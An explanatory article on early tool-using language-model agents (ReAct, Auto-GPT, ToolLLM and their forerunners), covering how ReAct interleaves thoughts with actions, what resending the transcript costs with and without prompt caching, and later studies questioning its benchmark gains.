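# ReAct, Auto-GPT and ToolLLM: three early designs for language-model agents that use tools

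## What is a tool-using language-model agent, and what came before these three?

A tool-using language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. Ordinary software carries out the actions, which may be web searches, calculations, file edits or requests to an online service. Three early designs appeared within ten months. ReAct (October 2022) is a method of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions. Auto-GPT (March 2023) is an open-source program that runs a model in a loop, letting it choose each next step toward a user's goal. ToolLLM (July 2023) is a dataset and training method for teaching models to use more than 16,000 web services, with an evaluator to test them.

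### What the model does by itself

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, a common word such as "beautiful" can be a single token, while a rarer one such as "Leiden" splits in two. The software running the model picks one of the possible next tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learned to assign these probabilities in training, by repeatedly predicting the next token in a very large body of text.

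The input text is called the prompt. The context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once, limits its length. A model on its own keeps nothing from one run to the next, so any fact it needs must either be in the prompt or have been learned during training. In a June 2023 overview of agents, the AI researcher Lilian Weng compares the context window to human short-term memory, which is also small and fills quickly.

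Suppose someone asks which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses this question as one of six examples, worked through by hand, that show a model what to do. A model that sees only the question may well get it right if its training text mentioned both magazines often enough. Few-shot examples, which are similar questions with worked answers added to the prompt for the model to imitate, show it what form the answer should take. Chain of thought also has the model write out its reasoning before the answer: *Arthur's Magazine* began in 1844, *First for Women* in 1989, so *Arthur's Magazine* came first. This often helps on problems with several steps. But both dates still come from the model's training, and the reasoning reads just as smoothly if the model has invented one of them.

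Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they want. This adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training, so the model keeps the behaviour without examples in the prompt. But someone has to produce the training examples, often thousands of them.

### Tools, scaffold and loop

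A language model alone cannot look anything up. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) listed what that year's models lacked: current information such as exchange rates, private information such as a company's client list, and dependable arithmetic. Tools can supply these. A tool here is any function that a program can run for the model, such as a search, a file write or a web request. Many tools work through an API, a documented interface through which one program requests data or actions from another.

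The model only produces text, so it needs an ordinary program, called the scaffold, to run tools for it. The scaffold builds the model's prompts, reads its output, runs any tool the output names and returns the result to the model. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program the harness, and define an agentic language model as the model plus the harness. A tool call is the part of the model's output that names a tool and gives its arguments. In 2022 it was usually a line of plain text that the scaffold had to parse, but later models can return it as structured data through an interface called function calling.

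For the magazine question, the scaffold first sends the model the question and some indication of which tools exist and how to call them. The model writes a tool call that names the search tool and gives *Arthur's Magazine* as the argument. The scaffold stops the model there, runs the search and adds the returned text, called the observation, to the prompt. This observation describes an American literary periodical published from 1844 to 1846. The scaffold then runs the model again on everything so far. The model writes a second search call, for *First for Women*, and the observation gives 1989 as the founding year. On the third run, the prompt contains both dates, and the model issues a final action that ends the loop and returns the answer.

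The full record of such an attempt is called a trajectory. In ReAct, it also contains thoughts, which are sentences the model writes for its own later use and which don't affect anything outside the transcript. For example, the model might write that 1844 comes before 1989.

A programmer could have scripted those two searches in advance. The loop matters more when a later step depends on an earlier result, as in another of the six questions that Yao and colleagues worked through. It asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends. The first search, for the orogeny, returns a page whose opening does not mention an eastern sector. The second step, a lookup within that page, finds that the sector extends into the High Plains. The third, a search for "High Plains", returns two different regions of that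 name. The fourth request, which nobody could have written before seeing that result, is narrower and produces the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

In the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward, the model acts as a policy, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything observed so far. Each step requires another run of the model, the growing transcript can fill the context window, and the model may never issue the final action, so scaffolds usually cap the number of steps.

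### Earlier systems

Most of this loop existed by December 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) fine-tuned the company's GPT-3 model to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of where it was and replied with a command to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, stop or take some other action. GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the team recorded about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version generated 64 answers to every question and kept the one that a separate scoring model ranked highest, so the figure overstates how well the model would do with a single attempt. Yao and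 colleagues later objected that the human feedback was expensive and that the model did no explicit reasoning between commands.

Robotics researchers came at the same problem from the physical side. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, a system that let a kitchen robot at Google follow loosely worded instructions. Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none. SayCan therefore confined the choice to a list of skills the robot had already learned, and scored each skill twice. The language model estimated the probability that the skill was the right next step for the instruction. A second learned function estimated the probability that the robot would succeed at it in its present situation. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product,

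p(success | situation, skill) × p(skill | instruction),

and the process repeated until "done" came out on top. Adding the second score nearly doubled performance over versions without it.

SayCan's language model received no feedback on whether a skill had worked. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), also at Google, pointed out that earlier planners assumed every step succeeded. Their system added feedback to the prompt as the robot worked: whether the last action had succeeded, which objects were in view, and how a person had answered a question. They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with random noise added to make actions fail. The arm sorted blocks into bowls of the same colour in 56% of attempts when the model received only a list of objects, in 70% when it was also told whether each action had worked, and in 82% when it instead received updates on which subgoals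 were complete. The researchers also added chain of thought to that last version, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain. Stacking all the blocks remained hard, with success rising from 4% to 26%. Yao and colleagues call Inner Monologue perhaps the closest earlier work to their own, but note that its "monologue" was limited to reports on the surroundings and the remaining goal, with little room for other kinds of reasoning.

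MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), which the company AI21 Labs described in May 2022, had more to do with the tools than with the loop. A router reads each request and passes it to the most suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database, or to a general language model if no other module fits. Karpas and colleagues tested how well a language model could pass problems to the calculator, which only required it to extract the numbers and the operation from a sentence. After training on single-digit sums, their system answered addition problems of up to nine digits without error. GPT-3, adding unaided, was correct on 80% of three-digit problems but only 9% of five-digit ones. However, a version of the system trained only on numerals scored just 16% when the same kinds of numbers were written as words, because the calculator, though working correctly, received the wrong input.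 Weng concludes that even with a reliable tool, much depends on the model's ability to judge when and how to use it.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, is sometimes grouped with these forerunners, although it appeared in February 2023, after ReAct but before Auto-GPT and ToolLLM. The researchers wanted a model to learn tool use without large amounts of human labelling. They gave GPT-J, a fairly small model, a handful of examples per tool and had it insert API calls that might be useful into ordinary web text. They ran all the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier for the model to predict, by a set margin, than either no call or the call without its result. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls in place.

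The finished model could stop mid-sentence while writing about 400 out of 1,400 participants, call a calculator, and continue with "29%". With 6.7 billion parameters, it beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, at completing factual statements. The method was inefficient for some tools, with more than a million documents yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls. The model also could not chain tools, because its training text contained no examples of one tool's output feeding another, and in the tests Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input. Under those conditions, it could not carry out the two lookups needed for the magazine question.

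### The three designs

Researchers at Princeton University and Google Research developed ReAct to interleave reasoning and action. Its first author, Shunyu Yao, did the work during an internship at Google. Chain of thought let a model reason at length but gave it no way to check facts. Systems such as WebGPT and SayCan could act, but gave the model little opportunity to write down a plan, identify a failed search or work out what to try next. Yao and colleagues had the model write both its reasoning and its actions in one stream of text. Their main experiments used one to six worked examples in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters, so trying the method on a new task required little more than writing out a few trajectories by hand.

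Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT in March 2023 as a working program, whereas the other two designs came out as research papers. A ReAct agent receives one task and stops when it has an answer, and a chatbot waits for the user's next message. Richards designed Auto-GPT to keep going without further instructions. The user states a goal once, then the model proposes each next step, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. By June, Weng was citing Auto-GPT, GPT-Engineer and BabyAGI as inspiring demonstrations of agents with a language model at the core.

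ToolLLM followed in July 2023, from a group led by Tsinghua University in Beijing, with members from Renmin University, Yale and the Chinese companies ModelBest, Tencent and Zhihu. It was designed to work with far more tools than earlier systems. ReAct's question-answering agent had three possible actions, and Toolformer had five tools. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs, and kept the 16,464 that passed their checks for quality and reliability. Users could not realistically choose from that many by hand, so the design includes a tool retriever, a search component that selects a few relevant APIs for each request.

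Qin and colleagues also wanted to make openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA better at using tools, since they were much worse at it than closed ones such as ChatGPT. To narrow the gap, they had ChatGPT produce worked examples on which to fine-tune LLaMA. In doing so, they found that because ReAct follows a single line of attempts, one mistaken call could leave the model repeating the same error. Even GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, often failed to find a working sequence of calls this way. They therefore developed a search procedure that lets the model abandon a line of calls and try another.

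## How does ReAct make a model reason and act in turn?

ReAct extends the loop of actions and observations with a kind of step in which the model only writes. Yao and colleagues describe this step in the notation of reinforcement learning, which helps explain how a sentence that changes nothing in the outside world can still change what the agent does next.

### Thoughts as actions

At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from A, the set of actions its environment accepts. The context cₜ is the record of all observations and actions so far:

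cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action aₜ in the context cₜ. In question answering, the first observation o₁ is the question, and the action set A consists of searches, lookups and final answers.

Working out the right action from the context sometimes takes a lot of reasoning, and a model that must output an action immediately has no room for it. In one household game, an agent that did not write out thoughts missed that the pepper shaker it needed was not in the sink, and it kept issuing commands that could not work.

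ReAct therefore enlarges the action set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything the model could write in ordinary language. An action from A adds both itself and its result to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). A thought âₜ from L adds only itself:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought produces no observation because it isn't sent to anything outside the transcript. It only adds a sentence to the model's input, so the next action comes from π(a | cₜ, âₜ) instead of π(a | cₜ). That sentence may repeat a fact from the middle of a long search result immediately before the model writes its action. Because the next action depends on this added text, a person can redirect the agent by rewriting a thought.

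A thought makes some actions more likely but does not determine which one the model takes. In one published transcript from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model was told to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips. It wrote in its thought that the pack of six was a good option, but then clicked apple cinnamon and, correctly, the pack of sixteen.

L has no limit, so learning from scratch which sentences are useful would be very hard for an agent. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by using PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters that could already write sensible sentences. The examples in the prompt showed it what kind of thoughts to write.

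### The examples and the three Wikipedia actions

A person writes each example by solving a task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. The prompts contain six examples for HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues picked the tasks at random from the training data and found that adding more examples did not help.

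The examples show the model several uses for a thought. One HotpotQA question asks after whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse, and also mentions that the musician Allie Goertz wrote a song about him. The opening thought keeps only the part about the name. Another question asks which of two titles, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*, is a documentary about Finnish rock groups. The search turns up a film about an American politician, and the next thought is that the answer must be *The Saimaa Gesture*, though the example never includes a search for that title. In a FEVER example, the claim is that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003. Wikipedia confirms the position but not the year. The next thought is that the year is unconfirmed, and the final answer is "not enough info".

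For both benchmarks the model has three actions:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns the five most similar titles.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like the find command in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` submits the answer and ends the attempt.

These tools are weak on purpose. The search needs the exact name of a page, even though much better retrieval systems existed in 2022. Yao and colleagues wanted the model to reach the right page by reasoning in words, roughly as a person using Wikipedia would.

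### The loop

PaLM was not open to the public, so Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, released code that runs the method on OpenAI's GPT-3. For HotpotQA, the loop comes down to this:

```
prompt = instructions + six examples + question
for i = 1 to 7:
    text = model(prompt + "Thought i:", stop at "Observation i:")
    thought, action = split text at "Action i:"
    observation = run(action)
    prompt = prompt + thought + action + observation
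    if action is finish: return its answer
return an empty answer
```

The model writes both the thought and the action in a single run. In every example, an observation comes right after an action, so the model would continue the pattern and make up a search result if the scaffold didn't stop it at the word "Observation".

The code allows the model at most 100 tokens per run. If the output does not split cleanly into a thought and an action, the scaffold keeps the first line as the thought and runs the model again for the action alone. After seven steps without a final answer, the scaffold submits an empty one. The paper also uses a limit of seven steps for HotpotQA, and five for FEVER, because more steps did not improve the results.

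### The Apple Remote question

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with a HotpotQA question about the Apple Remote. The question is what else can control the program that Apple originally designed the remote for, and it doesn't include the program's name.

The model's first thought breaks the question into two steps, looking up the Apple Remote and finding the program. The action is a search for "Apple Remote". The observation is the start of the Wikipedia page, which mentions Front Row, a media program for Mac computers.

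In its next thought, the model keeps only that fact from the passage and decides to find out what else can control Front Row. It searches for "Front Row", but Wikipedia has no page with exactly that name, so the observation is a list of similar titles.

In its third thought, the model notes that the search found no page and chooses "Front Row (software)" from the list. The search for that title succeeds, and according to the page, people can control the program with an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys.

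In its fourth thought, the model again extracts the relevant part. The question excludes the Apple Remote, which leaves the function keys, so the model submits "keyboard function keys" with the finish action. It has used four of its seven allowed steps.

Yao and colleagues also ran the question without some of these parts. With chain of thought alone, the model had no access to Wikipedia and started from the false statement that Apple designed the remote for Apple TV, so the rest of its reasoning was irrelevant. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that could act but not write thoughts took the same actions and received the same observations as ReAct. It had the sentence about the function keys in its context but still submitted a wrong answer. This comparison isolates what the final thought contributed, though it covers only a single question, chosen to show the method at its best.

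A model can also get this question wrong even when it writes out its reasoning. *ALR²* (2024) describes a test in which a model listed the relevant facts from long documents, then reasoned from them. It correctly listed Front Row, but then added that the Siri Remote, a later Apple product, also worked with the program, and answered "Siri Remote". In ReAct, the answer came from a page the model had just requested, although nothing in the loop checks that the model's thoughts describe its observations correctly.

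Researchers still use both the question and the pattern. In *TIMA* (2026), the model puts its thoughts and searches between pairs of tags instead of on numbered lines. In one transcript, it correctly names Front Row after a single search, then repeats a garbled sentence about the program over and over. A thought is generated text that stays in the context, so a bad one can affect every later step.

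### Dense and sparse thoughts

In question answering, the examples contain a thought before every action, because these tasks mostly require reasoning and take only a few actions. Yao and colleagues call these thoughts dense.

In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the model decides for itself when to write a thought. A typical task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. A household can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. A thought before every step would mostly repeat what the model had already written, so the ALFWorld examples include thoughts only where they are likely to help.

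One example trajectory, for the task of putting a clean lettuce on the dining table, has five thoughts and eight actions. The first thought divides the task into finding the lettuce, washing it and putting it on the table. Another is a common-sense list of places where the lettuce might be, starting with the fridge. The other three each come when one part of the task is complete, and name the next part. PaLM followed this pattern in the knife task. It wrote two planning thoughts, then visited eleven places in a row without writing another thought. It found a knife at the eleventh and then wrote that it should pick the knife up.

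Since thoughts and actions no longer alternate, the scaffold needs a way to tell them apart. In ALFWorld the model writes one line at a time and begins a thought with "think:". Yao's code sends every line to the game, including the thoughts, and replaces the game's reply to a thought with "OK." Unlike a real observation, this reply carries no information and only ensures that every line in the transcript has a response. Each thought also uses up one of the 49 turns the code allows, which is another reason to keep thoughts sparse.

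The WebShop prompt works the same way, with a single example. The shopper wants a three-ounce bottle of citrus deodorant for sensitive skin. The example includes two thoughts among its five actions, with one thought for choosing a product from the search results and the other for checking the scent and size options before buying.

### Falling back on a vote

ReAct can run out of steps, for instance when a search returns nothing useful and the model cannot come up with a better query. Yao and colleagues found that a model's reasoning tended to be better structured with chain of thought than with ReAct, but the model was more likely to invent facts. They therefore combined ReAct with self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common answer.

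Voting is only useful if the samples differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so every run would give the same chain. Yao and colleagues drew 21 samples at a temperature of 0.7.

They tested two rules for switching between the methods:

- **ReAct, then the vote.** The scaffold runs ReAct. If there is no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER, it uses the majority answer from self-consistency.
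- **The vote, then ReAct.** The scaffold samples n chains of thought. If the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, it discards the vote and runs ReAct. With 21 samples, 11 matching answers are enough to keep the vote and 10 are not.

Starting with ReAct worked better on HotpotQA, and starting with the vote worked better on FEVER. On HotpotQA, starting with ReAct normally takes at most seven runs of the model, plus 21 more if ReAct fails. Starting with the vote always takes 21 runs and may need up to seven more.

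Both rules use simple counts, so the scaffold can apply them without prompting the model to rate its confidence. But the counts miss some errors. If ReAct submits a wrong answer on its third step, the scaffold keeps it. The rule that starts with the vote reasonably treats disagreement among the chains as a sign that the answer is unreliable, but agreement does not prove that the answer is right. If most of the 21 chains had started from the same false statement about Apple TV and reached the same answer, the scaffold would have accepted it without searching.

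### What it costs to resend the transcript

At every step, the scaffold sends the model the whole transcript again. Suppose that the initial prompt, with its instructions, examples and question, is p tokens long, and that each step adds k tokens of thought, action and observation. The model then reads p tokens at step 1, p + k at step 2 and p + (i − 1)k at step i. Over n steps, the total input is

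np + k(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = np + kn(n − 1)/2

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, 300 tokens added per step and seven steps, the formula gives 14,000 + 6,300 = 20,300 input tokens. The finished transcript is only 4,100 tokens long, so the user pays for nearly five times as many input tokens as the transcript contains. The n² term matters more in longer runs. With the same p and k, the repeated steps cost more than the repeated prompt once a run reaches 15 steps, and 50 steps require 467,500 input tokens for a transcript of 17,000. The provider also charges for the model's output, but only once as output.

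Prompt caching has since made the repetition much cheaper. A model's internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results for that part. Willison (2024), in *14th August 2024*, pointed out that this suits conversations in which each new prompt includes a full copy of the transcript. It suits ReAct because the scaffold only adds to the end of the transcript.

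According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Prompt caching*, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal input price on most Claude models, 0.05 times on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Fable 5.2.

In the seven-step example, the scaffold writes each piece of input to the cache once, for a total of p + (n − 1)k = 3,800 tokens. It reads the other 16,500 of the 20,300 tokens from the cache because they are repeats. At the standard rates of 1.25 times the normal price for writes and 0.1 times for reads, the user pays as much as for 3,800 × 1.25 + 16,500 × 0.1 = 6,400 tokens at the normal price. The table gives the same calculation for longer runs.

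| Steps | Input tokens sent | Equivalent at full price, reads at 0.1 | Equivalent at full price, reads at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20,300 | 6,400 | 5,163 |
| 20 | 97,000 | 18,555 | 11,858 |
| 50 | 467,500 | 65,955 | 32,145 |

On Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, the input for 50 steps would cost $3.74 without caching and about 26 cents with it. The total still grows with the square of the number of steps, but the repeated part is so cheap that it takes many more steps to make up most of the bill. Caching also saves time. When Anthropic introduced caching, it reported that the wait for the first token in a ten-turn conversation with a long opening prompt fell from about 10 seconds to 2.5.

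These savings depend on the start of the prompt staying exactly the same. If the scaffold puts the current time at the top, or someone edits an early thought, the model has to process everything after the change again. By default, a cache entry also expires after five minutes without use, so if a slow tool takes longer than that, the developer pays to write the whole transcript to the cache again. The developer can choose a one-hour cache instead, but writing to it costs twice the normal input price. Caching also doesn't shorten the transcript, which still has to fit in the context window. If the scaffold deletes old observations to make room, it loses the cached results for everything after the deletion.

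## Does writing thoughts between actions improve the results?

Thoughts lengthen the transcript, which gives the model more text to process at every later step, so they are only worth writing if they improve the agent's results. In 2022, Yao and colleagues found gains ranging from about two percentage points on factual questions to more than 20 in a household game. When other researchers later repeated some of the tests on newer models, a few of those models did better without thoughts. Studies of models trained to reason suggest that thoughts help when the agent has to interpret what a tool returned or keep track of a long task. They seem to add nothing once their content is also in a file or a tool's output, and to hurt when the model thinks instead of acting or tells the user less as a result.

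### Questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on HotpotQA and FEVER with several kinds of prompt, all made from the same hand-written trajectories. They removed the thoughts to make acting-only examples, the actions and observations to make chain-of-thought examples, and all three to leave only the question and answer. The HotpotQA score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer, and the FEVER score is the percentage of claims the model classified correctly.

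| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, vote among 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best specially trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. PaLM with ReAct scored 27.4 in that HotpotQA test, but 29.4 on 500 randomly chosen HotpotQA questions in a separate comparison with GPT-3. The choice of questions can therefore change a score by as much as adding thoughts did, so differences this small are weak evidence by themselves.

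On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than chain of thought, and slightly worse than a prompt with no reasoning or searching. On FEVER, it beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that true and false claims in FEVER may differ only slightly, so looking up the facts matters more.

The ReAct paper compares ReAct with chain of thought on 200 hand-labelled HotpotQA trajectories, 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones for each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Among the correct answers, 14% of chain of thought's relied on something invented, compared with 6% of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of chain of thought's. ReAct's reasoning errors included a pattern not seen with chain of thought, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. In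 another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful and the model had difficulty recovering.

In almost three in ten of each method's failures, the answer was right but did not match the wording of the reference. Some reference answers were also out of date. For example, one HotpotQA question asked about the size of a hotel that had since grown. ReAct found the current figure, while the acting-only agent failed despite having the same access to the web.

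Among the prompting methods, combining ReAct with the vote worked best on both benchmarks. With three to five sampled chains, it matched a plain vote among 21. Systems trained specifically for these benchmarks still did far better. ReAct prompting also depended on a large model, and was the worst of the four basic prompts on PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, although fine-tuning reversed that.

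### Household and shopping tasks

Thoughts made a much bigger difference in ALFWorld, where a task takes many more actions. Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories for each of the six types of task, and made six prompts by using two of the three in different orders. They ran each prompt on 134 games not used in the examples. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of the games and the best acting-only prompt in 45%. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, succeeded in 37%.

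The paper's headline gain of 34 points compares the best of ReAct's six prompts (71%) with the best of eight BUTLER runs (37%). Anyone choosing a prompt in advance should expect less, since ReAct averaged 57% and its worst prompt reached 48%. Yao and colleagues give no average for acting only, but they report that ReAct's success rate was 62% higher than acting only in relative terms, averaged over the six prompts. That puts acting only at roughly 35% and the average gain from thoughts at a little over 20 points. Even the worst ReAct prompt beat the best acting-only one.

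Thoughts helped most on the three types of task that had an extra stage in the middle. With the best prompt for each type, they added 16 points when the agent had to clean an object before putting it somewhere, 22 when it had to heat one and 19 when it had to cool one. They added only four points for moving an object, six for examining one under a lamp and none for moving two. This fits Yao and colleagues' observation that the acting-only agent often failed to break a goal into stages or lost track of where it was.

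The ReAct paper also tested whether more limited thoughts would work as well. It rewrote the thoughts in the same trajectories in the style of Inner Monologue, a Google robot system that added feedback to the prompt. The new thoughts were more frequent, but they only broke down the current goal and named the current subgoal. They didn't cover whether a subgoal was complete, what the next one should be, or where an object might be according to common sense.

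With these restricted thoughts, the best prompt succeeded in 53% of games and the average was 48%, against 71% and 57% for ReAct, although the restricted version did better on cleaning tasks, by 68% to 58%. The restricted agent often misjudged whether it had finished a stage, and it struggled to guess where to look. The actions in the examples were the same, so the comparison tests the kind of thought rather than just the presence of extra text. It can't fully separate the effects of the thoughts' content and frequency, because the researchers changed both.

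In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for the acting-only agent. An agent that had learned from 1,012 human demonstrations succeeded in 29.1%, and further reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 requests did not improve its success rate. Human experts succeeded in 59.6%. They looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often than any of the agents.

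GPT-3 did slightly better than PaLM with the same method. It completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld tasks with the prompt that had worked best for PaLM, so the results did not depend on one company's model.

### Were the examples doing the work?

The strongest challenge to these results is *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), from Arizona State University. The researchers noticed that every ALFWorld prompt contained two examples of exactly the type of task the agent then had to do, so a model could do well by copying them and changing the objects. They therefore changed one feature of the examples at a time and left the test games unchanged. They ran two GPT-3.5 models on all 134 games and, to save money, ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

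| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced with a placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
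| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

All three OpenAI models did better when all the thoughts came at the start, so that the model planned once and then acted without further comment. The placebo was a sentence with no information about the task, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. It made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4 did better with it. Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the position of the thoughts nor their content explained ReAct's success.

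Claude 3 Opus fits that conclusion less well. The placebo cut its success rate from 56.6% to 30%. With 60 games, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so Claude's smaller changes could easily be due to chance, but a drop this large is unlikely to be.

The most striking result is in the last row of the table, where the examples came from a different type of task. For a cleaning task, the model might receive two examples of cooling something. No model completed more than 6.6% of games in this condition, even though the types of task share up to 80% of their actions. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of moving one object and had to move two, and its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were retrieving and adapting a similar example instead of reasoning about the task.

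The 2024 study had no acting-only agent, so it could not show directly what the thoughts added. The same researchers added one in a longer, peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025). A June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 70.0% of games when it only acted and 26.7% with ReAct. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better without thoughts (34.3% versus 27.6%), but GPT-3.5 Instruct (50.7% versus 44%) and Claude 3 Opus (56.6% versus 43.3%) did better with them. The benefit that Yao and colleagues found in PaLM therefore does not carry over to every model.

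The output format may be part of the reason. GPT-4o, a newer model, scored zero with every prompt because it kept adding explanations where the game expected only a command. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser for it because the other models had none. As a result, some failures in this experiment reflect how a model writes rather than how well it can plan. The researchers also found that the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

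Their WebShop results are harder to draw conclusions from. No model completed more than about 8% of requests with any prompt, compared with PaLM's 40.0% in 2022. The researchers suggest this is because their randomly drawn requests were less like the example in the prompt. GPT-4's scores of 8% for acting only and 4% for ReAct come from 50 requests, so they differ by only two purchases.

The challenge undermines the claim that ReAct's ALFWorld scores demonstrated general planning ability, but it is weaker evidence about the thoughts themselves. The researchers did not give the acting-only agent mismatched examples, so its score might have dropped sharply too. With all the thoughts placed at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when its two examples came from another type of task. This looks like a weakness of few-shot prompting in the models of that time, whether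 or not thoughts and actions alternate. The study also left out HotpotQA and FEVER, where the hand-labelled trajectories had shown a different benefit, fewer invented facts.

Its main finding applies less to current agents, which usually get few worked examples or none. The developer describes the available tools, and the model has learned in training how to call them. When there is no example to copy, similarity to one can't explain an agent's success. This doesn't settle whether the thoughts help, which researchers have since tested on newer models.

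### Thoughts in models trained to reason

Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. But a plan made at the start cannot account for what the tools return later. In March 2025, Anthropic tested a remedy by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool it could call to write down a thought between actions, much as in ReAct.

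The company gave the model a tool named "think". Its definition, reproduced in Willison's *The "think" tool* (2025), has one argument, a thought, and includes a note to the model that the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database". The scaffold only adds the thought to the log. As in ALFWorld, the model chooses when to write a thought.

Anthropic used τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves a simulated customer and must follow company policy while looking up and changing records. The success rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0% on the airline tasks and from 78.3% to 81.2% on the retail tasks, which have simpler rules. The gains persisted when Anthropic counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in every one of several attempts, up to five.

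The airline figure, though, measures the combined effect of the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool alone gave a smaller gain, similar to that of extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before the response begins. Nobody tested the prompt without the tool, so some of the 20 points may come from better instructions. The tool's effect was easier to isolate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, but it was much smaller. Adding a version of the tool there raised the score by 1.6% on average.

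The tool did not improve results when a task needed only one call or several independent calls, or when the instructions were simple and had few constraints. Anthropic recommends it for long chains of calls, detailed policies and decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The company has since updated its article to say that extended thinking has improved and that developers should use it instead in most cases.

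Other developers have trained models to alternate thoughts and actions. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes models from the company MiniMax that learned from transcripts with thoughts between tool calls. The scaffold keeps every thought in the transcript, as ReAct does. When the company's researchers removed the thoughts from earlier turns, performance fell across their agent benchmarks, most of all in long searches and software engineering. They give no scores for this comparison. Some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format, since the models had learned from transcripts that kept the thoughts.

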